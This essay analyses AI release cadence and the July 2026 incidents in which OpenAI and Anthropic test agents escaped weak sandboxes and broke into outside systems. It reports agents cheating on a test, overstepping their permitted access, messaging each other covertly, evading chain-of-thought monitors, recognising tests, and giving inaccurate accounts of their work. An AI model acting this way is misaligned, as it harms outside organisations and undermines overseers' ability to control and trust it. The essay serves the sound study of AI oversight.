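Developers can also try to raise the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous. They can give a new model to people who protect important software before everyone else gets it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 security flaws.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this decision as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. In each one-week round, the attacker tries to find a flaw or turn it into a working attack. The defender tries to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take about nine weeks to install. A better AI model makes each step more likely to succeed.

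When both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs an estimated seven weeks or so on average to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender needs about nine just to have a tested fix. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost twelve weeks, so the defender usually finishes first. In the game, giving both sides the same model doesn't help the defender much, however good the model is. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender ends up about as badly off as before.

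Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders a head start was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best head start was 24 weeks. It reduced the frequency of attacks by roughly a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

The general result is more convincing than the number of days. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The downside of delaying a release is also an assumption, and changing it changes the best head start. With one flaw instead of two, the median was 12 weeks.

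The game also includes only one developer. At the recent pace, about three new models would set an ECI record during a 168-day head start. If a competitor released one of them to everybody, attackers would catch up and most of the advantage would disappear.

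## A count from the incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies recognised these events as misbehaviour, which makes the events visible failures. Over the next four months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released at least 19 models. Only three or four of them are known to have set a record on the ECI, and OpenAI probably introduced just one new base model.

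### Which models failed

On 21 July, OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach on a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model it called even more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In a fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it had never meant to release and that was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The two accounts are compatible, since one model can be more capable than another of the same size, but outsiders can't place the internal model on the ECI, and none of the four counting rules would have included it.

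According to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), the Anthropic models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the tests went back to April. Anthropic released three more flagships between April and the disclosure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the last of them, Claude Opus 5, came out six days before the disclosure. It repeated the company's view that Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, posed very low alignment risk.

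OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In the terms of the earlier dispute over takeoff, it was a weak one, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take over anything. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. Uneven abilities should produce clumsy failures like this one, in which agents that could break into a company misjudged how their own test was scored.

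### The models released since

The table runs from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role, to 18 November, and includes what the developers did about the failures.

| Date (2026) | Models released | Response to the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI stops the tests, locks away the internal model's weights and discloses its role |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses its breaches |
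| August | | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest run; Anthropic pauses some tests and training environments |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 | |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI adds monitoring and alignment tests before internal use |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| During September | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
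| By 25 September | | OpenAI announces a wider pause |
| 28 September | | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | |
| October or November | GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | |

The dates for Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 come from the developers' own pages, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The dates for the Gemini 4 models come from TecAdmin, the timing of OpenAI's smaller models from Amar Ujala, and the rest from press reports. Google announced Argon on 30 September but restricted access to it at first.

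| Counting rule | 21 July to 18 November | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | At least 19 | Six days |
| New flagships of one developer | 4 at Anthropic, 2 at OpenAI, 2 at Google | One month at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and Google |
| New records on the ECI | At least 3 | 40 days or less |
| New base models | Probably 1 at OpenAI | Unknown |

Even the loosest count, 19, misses some changes. The safety documents listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* include October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that kept the same names. The count also includes both names in two Fable and Mythos pairs, though each pair is a single model.

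The flagship count for Anthropic is also generous, because it includes Opus 5, which Anthropic itself judged no more capable overall than Fable 5.

The ECI records belong to Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra, then one or both of the November flagships. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra "neck and neck" on the index, which makes it hard to say whether the later one set a record of its own. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

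The count of base models is the least certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data. Those changes would require new pretraining, so Astra probably has a new base. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra shares that base, or how many new bases Anthropic and Google trained.

### How long the warning took to work

The earlier calculation of useful warnings depends on how many release intervals a response takes. For OpenAI, the number of intervals depends heavily on when the warning began.

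OpenAI found the agents' activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. It released GPT-6 Astra, its first flagship with safeguards developed after the incident, 46 days after the alert. The recent average between ECI records is 53 days, so by this count the response took less than one model generation.

But the trouble had started by 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of this. They repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI had clearly treated misbehaviour as an ordinary fault.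 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

GPT-6 Astra was released 114 days after 12 May, or just over two average intervals, so the same formula gives two models for the length of the response. Two models did set ECI records in that time, Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after its staff had seen the early signs.

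Much of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI already ran automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, but not on these tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests that let a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this can save far more time than any change to the release schedule, if the monitors notice the problem.

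### The pauses and the shelved model

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and had not lifted that hold by 26 August, when it published its account of the break-in. The two-week pause had ended before GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

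Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Outside testing had resumed by November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2's underlying model before its release.

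OpenAI's September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

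At least part of that pause had ended by 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a tool-using model its staff were already using. The release doesn't show when the paused training resumed, because OpenAI may have done much of GPT-6.2's training before September.

OpenAI also cancelled a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, before its planned October release (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*). In internal tests, the model had behaved deceptively, acted without the user's permission and given inaccurate accounts of what it had done. This is the strongest action on the list because it kept a finished model from the public after staff had seen it fail. It also left a 75-day gap between the public releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and merged two of OpenAI's steps into one.

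After the shelving, OpenAI still released other models in the GPT-6.1 line, Sol in September and Terra later in the autumn. It documented Terra in an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card, which suggests that it considered Terra an update of Astra.

### What the newer models do in tests

OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident that gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and records whether it exceeds its permitted access. Without the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

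Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI expanded its section on the limits of this work to warn that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card gives two reasons for caution. Astra can detect when it is being tested, and it is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating things there. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples when Astra reasoned at length. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, monitoring Astra's actions alone worked better than it had for Sol.

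GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more awareness of being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier partly because of a similar fault, although the tests may have been different and the fault milder this time. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores are a sign that alignment has worsened, because good scores are less informative when a model recognises tests. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some biology tests and did worse on them as a result, whether or not it chose to. He still expects monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions to catch particular escape attempts for now.

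Anthropic has published a longer series. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. (Sonnet 5.5, a less capable model, did so in 5.1%.) The rate fell by about half with Mythos 5.1, the first generation after the disclosure, then to about a sixth of that level with Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

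With roughly 1,800 scenarios, the margin of error on a 3% rate is about 0.8 percentage points, so Mythos 5.2 did not measurably improve on Opus 5.5. It still left the sandbox in more than fifty scenarios.

Anthropic's newest models, like OpenAI's, suspected more often than any recent predecessor that they were being tested. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, Mythos 5.2 was also better at acting covertly than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when overseers couldn't read its reasoning. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 still scored low enough on the new tests of covert action that the company could rely on catching harmful acts. It rated the risk of dangerous misbehaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low", one step worse than Fable 5's "very low", although Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often.

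While training Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. The model performed about as well as Opus 5.5 on those skills while improving elsewhere. So if the limits hold outside the tests, a developer worried about an ability can reduce the jump in that ability between generations without giving up the whole release.

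### Whether the developers acted in time

Much of what followed supports the view that the warning worked. The developers saw the failures, investigated them, published accounts and built tests from what they learned. The measured behaviour became much rarer within one generation at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. OpenAI withheld a flagship model that fell short, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company has to be willing to slow down when it isn't confident enough in safety.

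OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so the original failure does not mean that customers had been using models that behaved this way. When OpenAI later added the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some tests.

However, the developers released stronger models before they had settled the causes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations 33 days after its disclosure. The model had an escape rate of 21% in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after its account of the break-in, while it was still reviewing how it had missed the early signs. Less than three weeks later, another agent got past its restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra then had a broadly similar failure, in which it did not stay within its authority.

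The independent investigation was also narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore left out the two months in which the behaviour developed and the six days after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

The evidence that the warning changed what developers did is stronger than the evidence that it solved the problem. The rates fell on tests that resemble the original failure, but the models became better at recognising tests over the same period. The failure of 20 September is stronger evidence than the test scores because it happened during ordinary training, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. But OpenAI caught it and stopped the affected run, whereas in the spring it had let similar behaviour continue for weeks.

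### How far these models are from danger

The incidents give a rough lower edge for the warning window but no upper edge. Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest known ECI score of the models named in the two incidents, 155.9, so the window starts at or below that score. GPT-6 Astra scores 167. If Astra is still below the danger level, the window is more than 11 points wide, which would leave room for several warnings. At least four record-setting models since Opus 4.7 would then fall within it.

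Nobody can confirm the condition. OpenAI has kept control of GPT-6 Astra, but the danger level concerns an AI that acts against its developers, and Astra may not be trying to. A model that follows its instructions would look equally controllable above or below that level. OpenAI gives Astra's cyber abilities its highest rating, Critical, because with the right tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating measures the harm Astra could do and doesn't show whether OpenAI could stop it.

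The window may also have been open for much longer. Both companies found these failures in cyber tests with weak containment, and similar tests might have produced similar failures in older models. The record also excludes models that misbehaved unnoticed. The July agents were conspicuous because they caused an outage at OpenAI, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges, among other limits of its safety case, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
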